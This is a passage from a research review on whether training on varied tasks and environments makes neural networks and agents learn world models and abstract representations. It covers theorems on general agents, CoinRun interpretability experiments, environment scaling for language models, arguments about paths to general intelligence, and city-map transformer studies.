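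|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate, since at depth 1,001 even an agent with δ = 0.9 must have learned P to within about 0.07. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 1,001, the permitted error is about 0.0015, which is larger than P itself, so a very capable agent might still have learned nothing about the event.

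### The either-or proof

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two predictions. For example, suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, returning to the same spot after each push, and the door opens on 30% of pushes. The robot can satisfy the goal either by first turning left and then having the door open at most k times, or by first turning right and then having it open more than k times.

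The robot has no control over how often the door opens, so its only real decision is the first turn. An optimal robot turns right when k is 20, because the door will probably open more than 20 times, and switches to turning left when k reaches 30, the median number of openings. An observer can raise k one step at a time, watch when the first turn changes, and infer the robot's estimate of the probability, 30/100, without looking inside it.

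An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, but δ limits how much more likely the rejected alternative can be, which keeps the switch near the median. Each push adds two subgoals, one for returning and pushing and one for the outcome. The first turn adds another, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. More pushes give a more precise estimate of the probability, just as 1,000 coin tosses give a better estimate than ten of how often a coin lands heads.

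The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only about n of them. These goals are unwieldy, since "the door opens at most 50 times out of 100" covers an enormous number of sequences of outcomes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough. For example, the robot could choose between "the next push opens the door" and "the next s pushes all fail". If P is 0.3, three failures in a row are likelier than one success (0.34 against 0.30), but four failures are less likely (0.24). A robot that chooses the likelier option for both s = 3 and s = 4 reveals that P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

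### Why many short goals are not enough

The bound is undefined at n = 1 because its denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, which pursue only goals whose outcome depends on the next state alone. They show that even an agent that is optimal at all of these goals needs no world model.

Suppose the goal is to reach s′ immediately, and one action succeeds with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The agent picks the first action. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so an observer can tell which action is more likely to succeed, but almost nothing about how likely either is to succeed. In the proof, all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't rule out any value between 0 and 1.

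Having many goals doesn't by itself force an agent to learn a world model. A world with 20 states has more than a million different sets of target states, and an agent could be optimal at reaching all of them in one step without having learned any transition probabilities. One-step questions can reveal more about a classifier in the setting of Vafidis and colleagues because it outputs probabilities, whereas an agent outputs only a choice between options. Inferring transition probabilities from an agent's choices requires goals with several steps, in which probabilities multiply or accumulate.

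### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then had each agent choose between goals of up to a given depth and estimated the world's transition probabilities from its choices.

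With goals of depth up to 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for the agents with the least experience to 0.066 for those with the most. With goals of depth up to 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031. Deeper goals cut the error by more than half for the most experienced agents but by only about 9% for the least experienced, presumably because the procedure can't recover knowledge that an agent lacks. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that δ is below 1 for every goal. The estimates were still fairly accurate, so low average failure seems to be enough in simple worlds.

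The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would learn a world model from facing many goals if it weren't designed to build one. The agents tested were model-based, so each one built an explicit table of transition probabilities from its experience and used it to choose actions. Recovering the table was still a real test of the procedure, which used only the agents' choices.

### Random agents and hidden states

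The original theorem covers agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the state of the world. Cifuentes removes both restrictions. An observer can still estimate the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that acts partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. This style of proof needs that limit because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet an observer learns nothing from its behaviour. The error bound is also somewhat looser, at about 0.032 instead of 0.024 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 1,001.

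The result also holds if the agent gets only partial or noisy observations of the state, and even if all states look identical. This is possible because the theorem starts from an agent that is already good at goals that refer to the real states. It doesn't require that the agent could have learned how states change from its observations. Such an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has done so. In the door example, it could wander at random until it happened to have pushed 100 times, but it would still need to know how likely the door was to open in order to choose its first move well.

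Cifuentes notes that the result no longer holds if the goals refer to observations, since an agent in a world where everything looks the same could then be optimal while knowing nothing about the hidden states. A penalty for taking too long might also break the proof, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. Most learners receive rewards or labels that depend on something measurable, so the extension has limited relevance to them. It shows that an agent whose goals concern the hidden state must know the world even with randomness and limited observations, but it doesn't explain how the agent could gain that knowledge.

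### When do two networks have to agree?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize the earlier claim that hard tasks have few solutions. They want to explain why networks trained on vision, hearing or language often match brain recordings. They distinguish two degrees of agreement between networks. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, converts one layer's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual units also correspond one to one, apart from their scale. Rotating a layer's activity preserves weak alignment but usually destroys strong alignment.

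The theory mainly covers networks of ReLU units or smoothed versions of them. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. It counts as used if some of the task's inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer responds to the difference. The hardness of a task, for a given layer, is the smallest number of used units with which a network of a given architecture can solve the task to a chosen standard. A minimal network is, roughly, one with no more units than it needs.

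According to the weak–strong theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every used unit in the earlier layer of one network matches a unit in the other. In a layer of 100 units, this guarantees that at least 90% match if the task requires 90 of them, but only that at least 5% match if it requires five. The proof uses the kink in the ReLU function, the point at which the unit switches on. A linear map can stretch or rotate a representation, but it can't smooth out a kink. For the two networks to remain weakly aligned after the units have acted, their kinks must be in the same places, which is possible only if the units correspond.

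By the zippering theorem, if two minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task are weakly aligned at the final layer, they are also weakly aligned at every earlier layer. The weak–strong theorem then implies that their units match. Both theorems have approximate versions for imperfectly aligned networks. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similar solutions in brains and artificial networks are probably inevitable when the task is hard enough.

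A single demanding task could require every unit in a layer, even if a long list of easy tasks would require very few, so hardness in this sense isn't a count of tasks or goals. The theory therefore supports Cao and Yamins's original principle more directly than the version about the number of tasks. However, the theory is about agreement between networks, which is only indirect evidence of abstraction.

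Minimality is the most restrictive condition, since large networks often have many more units than their tasks require. Adding units to a layer while the task stays the same weakens the guarantee, yet Huh and colleagues cite studies in which larger networks had more similar representations. Both may hold, because larger networks usually get harder training, but the theorem can't explain the similarity between networks with a lot of spare capacity. Kumar and colleagues' skull networks produced the same picture with very different internal organisation, but they aren't a counterexample, because they relied largely on kinds of unit the theorem doesn't cover and may well have had more units than a skull requires.

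### Competence comes first

The theorems about classifiers and agents both assume a learner that is already competent. They show what such a learner must have learned, but not whether training would make it competent. Vafidis and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the result applies however the learner became competent, whether through labelled examples, self-supervised training or some other route. But it also means the theorems don't show that adding tasks to a training set will produce an abstract representation. With more tasks, the learner might become competent at all of them, or it might learn a collection of shortcuts that works on the training examples.

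Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents did very well on the training levels, but they learned to pursue one goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to them, because it requires competence at a wide range of goals, which in CoinRun would include "go to the left-hand wall" and "reach the coin wherever it is". The theorem is more useful in reverse. If an agent's choices aren't consistent with any accurate model of the world, it can't be reliably good at long goals, whatever its score in training.

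A world model can be just a table of outcomes, so showing that an agent has one doesn't show what form its knowledge takes. In a room with 100 squares and a slippery floor, where each of four moves succeeds with probability 0.8, one agent could store that probability once and another could store 400 separate numbers, one for each combination of square and move. The either-or procedure would recover the same world model from both. Richens and colleagues make the related point that their theorem shows a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A limit on memory could favour storing the probability once, but that would be an inductive bias.

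For classifiers, Vafidis and colleagues show that a linear readout can recover the factors, which is a result about the form of the representation. This is easier in their setting because the boundaries are flat in the space of the factors, so the natural quantity to compute for each task is already a weighted sum of factors. They extend the theorem to boundaries that curve gently compared with the size of the noise, and leave open which more complicated boundaries preserve the result.

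### Varied demands and varied scenery

None of these theorems requires a variety of environments. In the classification problem, one fixed function of any complexity turns the latent factors into observations. Richens and colleagues tested their agents in a single environment with 20 states and no images. Only the questions the learner has to answer, or the goals it has to reach, vary. The theorems therefore concern the tasks and goals in an environment, and provide no support for adding more levels or more realistic images.

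Coverage is harder to dismiss, because varied experience can be necessary for becoming competent even though it does not appear in the theorems. An optimal classifier is by definition optimal at every point that might occur, and a competent agent must succeed from wherever it starts. A learner that has explored only a small part of its world will usually fall short of these standards, as the agents with 500 steps of experience did.

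The demands can also come from the agent itself. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that invent their own skills without external reward. Each skill is a direction in the feature space that the agent's network learns, and the agent practises changing its features in that direction. Meanwhile, the network learns to tell from two successive observations which skill the agent was practising. Under certain assumptions, changes in the learned features are then a linear function of changes in the true state of the world, so a robot with only a camera could learn to encode its position in a maze.

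One assumption, that the skills together span all the dimensions of the state, resembles the full-rank condition for classifiers. The skills must also be distinguishable, which rules out an agent that behaves just as randomly whichever skill it is meant to practise. More demanding assumptions include that the changes of state are spread evenly over all directions and that training finds the best possible solution. The result allows any linear map, so it doesn't guarantee right angles. Still, it suggests that an agent could generate enough varied demands by itself.

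An agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to reach new goals in a familiar one, so varied goals in a single environment can't teach it everything. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, in which an agent must learn a causal model because it has to adapt to changes in the environment itself. Suppose the state includes a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading. To plan well in the unchanged room, an agent needs only the probability of each combination of the two after each action, and these probabilities are generally compatible with either one causing the other. But if someone breaks the thermometer, an agent that doesn't know which one causes the other can't predict whether the room will stay warm.

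## Do agents trained in more varied worlds form more abstract representations?

The theorems about tasks and goals do not cover what happens when the world itself varies, and researchers have mostly studied that question by experiment. In the most direct experiment, published in 2020, Jacob Hilton and his collaborators trained agents on different numbers of CoinRun levels and then examined the networks' internals. Most other experiments of this kind have measured only how well agents perform in worlds they have not seen.

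### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton's team began with a single agent, which trained for about 2 billion time steps and got a newly generated level each time it played. It saw one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and had no memory, so the game displayed the agent's speed in a corner of the image. After training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

To find what the network had learned, the team used attribution, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. The output was the critic's estimate of future reward, which in CoinRun is roughly the probability of reaching the coin. They computed attributions for one hidden layer over a few thousand images and compressed them into a handful of directions, which they called features. They then looked at the image patches that activated each feature most strongly. Some features responded to coins, and others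 to buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

The team could find such features only when the agent had trained on many random levels, so they proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. "Level of abstraction" here means a scale of description, such as patches of colour, whole objects, or the rules that objects follow. This is a looser idea of abstraction than the geometric one of straight lines and right angles.

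Hilton's team argue separately for each half of the "if and only if". For "only if", they reason that people can make sense of a feature only if it is fairly general, and that a network doesn't need to learn general features when it can memorise a few levels instead. Their argument for "if" is weaker. They suggest that diversity is very often enough, because a lack of it is usually what limits generalisation, but they don't expect it to be enough in every case, since a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

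### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, the team chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agent networks for each number. They tested every network on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and 10,000 drawn from all possible levels. Two of the researchers then independently rated the eight features the method extracted from each network, without being shown how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the critic's estimate in a sensible way. A feature that tracked background scenery, for example, scored badly.

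The table gives averages across the two networks. For the ratings, it gives the average and range across the four combinations of network and rater.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
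| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so these differences barely showed in training performance. The networks trained on few levels succeeded in a different way. In a network trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained until the end. The features it used for this responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

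Generalisation and interpretability both improved with more training levels, but at different points. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points while the interpretability ratings stayed low. Most of the rise in the ratings came between 3,000 and 30,000 training levels, when the agents already completed at least 90% of unseen levels. So an agent can complete most new levels even when people can make sense of only about a third of its features. Interpretable features seem to accompany the final improvement from good to nearly perfect generalisation.

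The ratings were noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels, because a smooth graph of the critic's estimate suggests memorisation. They stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, because the work was tedious, and this could exaggerate the trend. But all eight ratings of the networks with 30,000 or 100,000 levels were higher than any rating of a network with 3,000 or fewer. Random disagreement between raters is unlikely to produce this gap, though a shared expectation could contribute to it. Hilton's team describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

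### Were the features abstract?

The raters' criterion resembles the mango test, because a feature that responds to buzzsaws wherever they appear encodes them the same way across situations, including levels the network has never seen. However, the team did not fit a probe to some levels and test it on others, so they did not measure abstraction directly. Their method also tended to pick out single channels of the layer. If a network encoded buzzsaws consistently but across many channels, the method could miss this and the network would get a low rating. The experiment therefore links variety to features that people can read, and it may understate how abstract the representations were in networks trained on few levels.

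The team did check that their main agent used its features. They edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Buzzsaws now caused it to fail 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. A single edit changed how the agent dealt with buzzsaws across thousands of layouts, as we would expect if the agent used the same code for buzzsaws in all of them.

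The edit only partly blinded the agent, though. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so the edit caused about 40% as many of these failures as invisible buzzsaws did. The network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Even an agent trained on an endless supply of levels represented the same object in more than one way, which is a mild version of the fracture in Kumar and colleagues' skull networks. The main agent also had a feature for coins, but the displaced-coin experiments showed that an agent can do well on CoinRun without learning to pursue them.

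### Which kind of variety matters?

CoinRun rearranges its objects in every level, but it draws them from a small set of pictures and always applies the same simple rules. The interpretable features appeared in the third of the network's five image-processing layers, which locates objects. The features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours, and those in later layers mixed several objects and were hard to decipher. So the clear features appeared in the layer that represents what the game randomises, the positions of objects.

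This match is suggestive, but the team noticed it before they stated the hypothesis, so it can't serve as an independent test. They also studied only one game, so they didn't test whether the clear features move when the randomness is at another level. Middle layers might be easier to interpret for some unrelated reason.

The team did try to add variety at a lower level. They had been using a technique that starts from random noise and gradually changes it until it strongly activates a chosen unit. In a network trained on photographs, this produces recognisable textures and shapes, but in the CoinRun network it produced clouds of colour. They retrained the network on a version of the game with procedurally generated pictures for the objects, and also tried adding noise to the images. Neither had any noticeable effect.

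They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual skill, even with new pictures. An agent can identify objects from a few pixels, and these shortcuts still work despite the added variety. The agent's mistakes fit this explanation. For one time step, its estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall and the network mistook it for a coin.

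Hilton's team conclude that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. This is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If varied training fails to produce interpretable features, a defender can reply that it was the wrong kind of variety. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to specify in advance which kind is relevant.

### Behaviour in unseen worlds

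Other experiments on agents support the claim that more varied worlds improve generalisation, but they provide less evidence about representations. The game suite Procgen, which includes a version of CoinRun, was designed for such experiments. In one test in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents played the levels of each game in a fixed order, starting again from the first level whenever they failed. They learned to get through the early levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

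*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 in multiplayer games. As the number rose, agents performed slightly worse on the training levels, and the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones shrank substantially. The size and pattern of the effect varied considerably between games. The experiment measured rewards and did not examine the agents' internal representations.

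DeepMind varied the games as well as the levels. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), its Open-Ended Learning Team trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. After training on millions of different tasks, the agents could make progress in games they had never played, such as hide-and-seek. The team also found patterns of activity in the agents' networks that corresponded to general facts about a game, such as whether the agent was achieving its goal. This analysis did not establish that less varied training would have produced worse representations.

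DeepMind's next agent, AdA, trained in a larger version of XLand and learned to improve over several attempts at an unfamiliar task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the Adaptive Agent Team reported that AdA adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. A richer set of training tasks improved this ability, but so did a larger network and a longer memory. These comparisons measured behaviour rather than representations. They suggest that the benefit of a varied environment depends partly on the learner's capacity to use it.

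Robot experiments help separate the effect of more situations from the effect of more data. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues trained robot arms on human demonstrations. Success in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of training places and objects, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a household robot in up to about 100 homes. With about 100 training homes, the robot did about as well in new homes as a version that had trained in the test homes themselves. Neither result shows whether the networks encoded a cupboard or a cup the same way in every kitchen.

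More variety can also make an agent worse. *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021) compared agents trained in text-based fantasy worlds, some produced by a careful procedure and others assembled at random. The random worlds were more diverse but less coherent. In one set of tests, agents trained only in random worlds scored 0.017 for achieving both types of goal in a quest, compared with 0.155 for agents trained in the carefully generated worlds. Scores rose fairly steadily as the share of random worlds fell.

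A generator can also produce many levels that have different parameters but present the same problem. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (2024) argues that in flexible simulators, random changes to a level's parameters may rarely make a meaningful difference to what the agent has to do. Its method searches for levels that differ in features chosen beforehand, such as features likely to vary in the tasks the agent will eventually face. This can create useful variety, but only if the designer, or a sample of future tasks, can indicate which differences will matter.

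### What counts as another environment for a language model?

Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, training them by reinforcement learning on growing collections of environments. "Environment" has several meanings in this work. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes collecting more experience in a fixed environment, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. A result about one of these may not apply to the others.

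Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments by hand. Each has one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. In one environment, for example, the model has to sort a list of numbers, and in another it has to complete a Sudoku grid. In the terms used here, they are closer to types of task than to worlds. Once the model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems in its current range, the generator starts to include harder ones.

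Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four small language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger collection contained all the smaller ones, and the training set-up was otherwise identical. All four models did better on the unseen environments when trained on more environments. Because one environment can generate unlimited problems, the models trained on a single environment had plenty of data but less variety in the kinds of problem they saw.

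This is good evidence that training on varied tasks improves performance on new ones, but the improvement has two possible explanations. Facing many kinds of problem may push a model towards general methods, such as checking an answer or breaking a problem into parts. Alternatively, a collection of 256 environments is more likely to include one that closely resembles each test environment, so the model could succeed by learning more specialized methods. Close resemblances are quite likely because all 400 environments came from the same designers and the same kinds of source. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

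When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments, its average score on six established reasoning tests rose by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the model's original data added only 0.49 points, even with over three times as much computing power. The new training differed from the old in both content and adaptive difficulty, so this comparison doesn't show that variety caused the whole difference. In a separate comparison, training on the same 256 environments consistently worked better with adaptive difficulty than with a fixed range.

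Other studies have trained models to use software tools. In *Agent-World* (2026), a team from Renmin University of China and ByteDance used language models to build 1,978 environments, each with a database and tools for reading or changing it. An agent might have to check that a flight has free seats, book it and update a calendar. The team reports that agents trained in more environments did better on tool-use tests.

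*EnvFactory* (2026) compared 50, 75 and 85 tool environments and found that three models of different sizes improved at each step. It describes the returns as diminishing because the step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were equally useful.

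*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments. In one environment, the model had to work out a program's output, and in another it had to find an input that would produce a given output. The model trained on the artificial problems did better on mathematics tests, which neither set targeted. It was also more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. This suggests that a smaller but more varied set of problems can be better for training than a larger one, though real and artificial problems may also differ in quality or difficulty.

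### Training on hidden rules

A stricter test of generalisation is to change the rules and have the agent discover them. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of puzzle games in which the player draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths are solutions, and the player learns about them mainly by submitting a path and seeing which cells break a rule. The researchers trained language models on 22 games and tested them on 17 private games with rules absent from training.

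The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human average to solve a level gets a quarter of the credit, and matching people on every level gives 100. Training raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, from 2.1 to 5.4 on the first five levels of the private games, and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. A model with 9 billion parameters trained on the same games in the same way but showed no improvement in training or on the eight games used for validation, so this amount of variety was not enough for every learner.

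Ning and colleagues also tested the model with the rules provided, to help identify what training had changed. Before training, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 9.1 on the validation games with general advice about how to play and 10.1 with a full statement of the rules. After ten rounds of training, it scored 20.2 with the advice and 47.7 with the rules. So the model could hardly use the rules before training, even when it had them. Much of what it learned may have been how to apply a known rule to a board. That skill carries over to new rules, but it doesn't require a general way to discover them.

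Some of the improvement did extend to discovery. The trained model gained an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests that involved breaking ciphers, finding physical laws and testing hypotheses. These tests also measure only behaviour, so they can't show whether the model now encodes different rules in a shared form.

The researchers trained their model on the same boards each time and argue that varied boards are unnecessary, because the gains carried over to new boards with the same rules. In one game, after ten rounds, the average number of levels completed rose from 1.19 to 6.44 on the training boards and from 0.75 to 5.94 on the new ones. In another of the four games, the model made no clear progress on either set of boards. The researchers did not train a model on varied boards for comparison, so more layouts might have helped further.

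The result still seems to conflict with the CoinRun study, in which agents trained on 100 fixed levels failed more than a third of new levels, but the learners were very different. The CoinRun networks started from random weights and had to learn everything from their training levels. Qwen3.8-27B had already trained on other data, and it made only 240 attempts at each game, which gave it fewer opportunities to memorise the boards. How much variety a learner needs probably depends on what it already knows and how long it trains.

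### Easy paths and hard paths

All these experiments tested whether variety improves generalisation within a limited range. A more ambitious hope is that a complex enough set of tasks would produce general intelligence, the ability to do a very wide range of things, including many that training did not cover. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that this outcome might be rare. His argument is about capability, but it is relevant to abstraction because both depend on whether training produces a general solution or a collection of narrow ones.

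Ngo describes training as gradient descent moving downhill on a landscape where each point is a possible network and its height is that network's error. An environment leads to general intelligence if generally intelligent networks have much lower error than others, and if downhill steps usually lead to them rather than to a valley of specialised skills. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments meet both conditions, while under "hard paths" few do, even among collections of many separate tasks.

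Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is historical. Researchers once expected that playing chess well would require general intelligence, but the programs they built could only play chess. Go and StarCraft turned out similarly. His explanation is that training rewards a network only for its performance on particular tasks, and never directly for methods that would work on others. Designers can add tasks, but they can't include everything they would eventually want a generally intelligent system to do. Regularisation might help, though Ngo was unsure whether preventing overfitting in the usual sense would produce such broad generalisation.

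One objection is that humans evolved general intelligence without anyone designing their environment for it. Ngo replies with an anthropic argument, one that takes into account the conditions needed for anyone to be asking the question. Suppose that general intelligence evolves on half of all planets with animals if the paths to it are easy, but on one in a thousand if they are hard. An outside observer who picked such a planet at random and found general intelligence there would have strong evidence for easy paths, by a factor of 500. But people could only have found themselves on a planet where it had evolved. Ngo concludes that its evolution on Earth shows that suitable environments exist, but not that they are common. Some philosophers dispute this reasoning because they hold that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers.

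To get around the problem, Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which other animals are given as many neurons as humans have, without any added weight or energy use. Their bodies stay the same while their brains evolve for 100 million years. He expects that most species would become cleverer in ways that suited their surroundings, but would never do advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to benefit from language, for instance, or lack the limbs to use complex tools. If so, human intelligence may have depended on an unusual combination of conditions, such as large groups, dexterous fingers and a long childhood. Ngo acknowledges that this evidence isn't fully independent of the anthropic problem, since other animals share part of their evolutionary history with humans.

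One commenter argued that a shortage of environments was not holding the field back, since a lack of simulators had not kept anyone from mastering Go and a lack of levels did not explain poor results on Procgen. Ngo replied that the relevant question was whether better environments would make progress much faster, but he conceded that his case was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades.

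Another commenter pointed out that an artificial system doesn't have to invent language, because it can learn from what people have already written. GPT-3 had acquired many human-like concepts this way, and the commenter thought its architecture limited it more than its environment did. Ngo accepted the point about language and revised his essay, but thought text prediction might stop producing improvements before models learned to reason well. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for his newsletter, wrote that GPT-3's generality had made him more confident that designing a suitable environment would not be too hard. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

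GPT-3's training text, however, covered an enormous range of subjects and kinds of writing, even though its only task was next-token prediction. GPT-3 therefore does not show that a poor environment is enough. It is better evidence that a designer can obtain variety without working out which features of the environment matter. Ngo still gave variety an important role in his podcast interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that a system can succeed in a narrow domain by memorising rules of thumb, but that it needs more than memory when it faces a wide range of environments, a long time horizon or scarce data. He called it an open question how much structure designers must build into a learner and how much it can acquire for itself.

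### Recent results on unfamiliar games

Recent models' performance in unfamiliar games has made the strongest version of hard paths less plausible. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported a best score of 0.50% for the leading AI models of the time. By July, the foundation's "Claude Opus 5" reported that Anthropic's model of that name had reached 30.16%.

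In September, the foundation reported in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model and manages its memory. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is better for comparing the model with others. The difference also shows that a score on unfamiliar games depends on more than what the network learned in training.

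These results show that systems can learn to cope with games whose rules they have to discover, but not what kind of training made this possible. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training data. The company may have trained it on thousands of similar games, since Ning and colleagues showed that a largely automatic process can produce them. If so, the results would support the value of varied training, though over a narrower range than "general intelligence" suggests. Or the ability may come mostly from text and greater scale, and practice in varied games would have contributed little.

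The private games of Ning and colleagues provide a partial check, because their rules are new and the researchers did not let the models run code. Astra solved 23% of the levels, about as many as the best of the 18 models tested. This understates how many it could have solved, since each run ended at the first level the model failed. On the first five levels of the validation games, Astra scored 63.7 without the rules and 98.6 with them, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules rather than applying them. Discovering the rules is also the part of the problem where knowledge from earlier games would have to carry over in some general form.

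A high score doesn't guarantee that this has happened. When Ning and colleagues let Claude Opus 5 write and run code on the private games, its score rose from 30.6 to 68.1. When they counted only the levels for which the model had worked out the winning moves without code, the score fell to 4.4. The model may still have understood some of the rules, because a program can test a hypothesis as well as search for a path. But in many cases it could find a solution by trying paths until one worked.

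## Does it matter which tasks and situations a sequence model's data cover?

Outsiders can't trace the skills of a model like Astra to its training data, but researchers can train small sequence models on data from worlds they have designed or fully mapped. They can choose which tasks and situations the data cover, then compare what the model learned with the world itself.

### Seven tasks on one map

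Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used a map of the world's 5,075 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city had an arbitrary code, and transformers learned to complete short statements about the cities using these codes. For example, "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two cities. The seven tasks were distance, angle, compass direction, triangle area, perimeter, whether a point is inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross. The data never included the cities' coordinates, so a network could encode them only by inferring them from the answers.

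Park first trained a separate network on each task. The networks arranged the cities very differently. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a curved sheet, the compass direction task a set of fragments, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of the networks, so using only a probe would have made them look more alike than they were.

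Park compared the networks using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. Networks trained on a single task had fairly low scores, and results varied with the random seed even when the task was the same. When Park trained each network on two tasks, the scores rose substantially, even between networks with no task in common. For example, a network trained on distance and triangle area resembled one trained on the inside task and perimeter. In the later layers, networks with no shared tasks had an average score of about 0.85 when trained on two tasks each, and about the same when trained on three.

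This is some of the most direct evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had sorted finished networks by how many tasks they could do, but Park set the number of tasks in advance. The single-task networks were accurate at their own tasks, so better performance doesn't explain the convergence. Park calls the evidence partial because all the networks had the same architecture. Most of the convergence came with the second task, so there is little reason to expect that networks need many tasks to converge in a world this simple.

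Variety also helped networks learn the crossing task. No network learned it when trained on it alone, but every network did when Park paired it with any other task. Park suggests that the easier task produced a map of the cities, which the network could then use to decide whether lines crossed. So a second task can help a learner reach the competence that the theorems about tasks and goals assume.

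A network trained on all seven tasks learned them all. When Park plotted its activity along the main directions of variation, a recognisable map of the world was visible without any probe. This is slightly surprising, because the network did one task at a time, cued by the task's name, and Vafidis and colleagues don't expect such networks to form disentangled representations. But a map can be visible in a plot without having its axes at right angles, so the two results may be compatible.

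### A hundred new cities

Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task network further on examples that included them. These examples came from only one or two tasks and were mixed with some of the original data and a small sample of all the tasks. If the network used a single map for all seven tasks, learning a new city's location from one task should have let it answer the other six kinds of question about that city.

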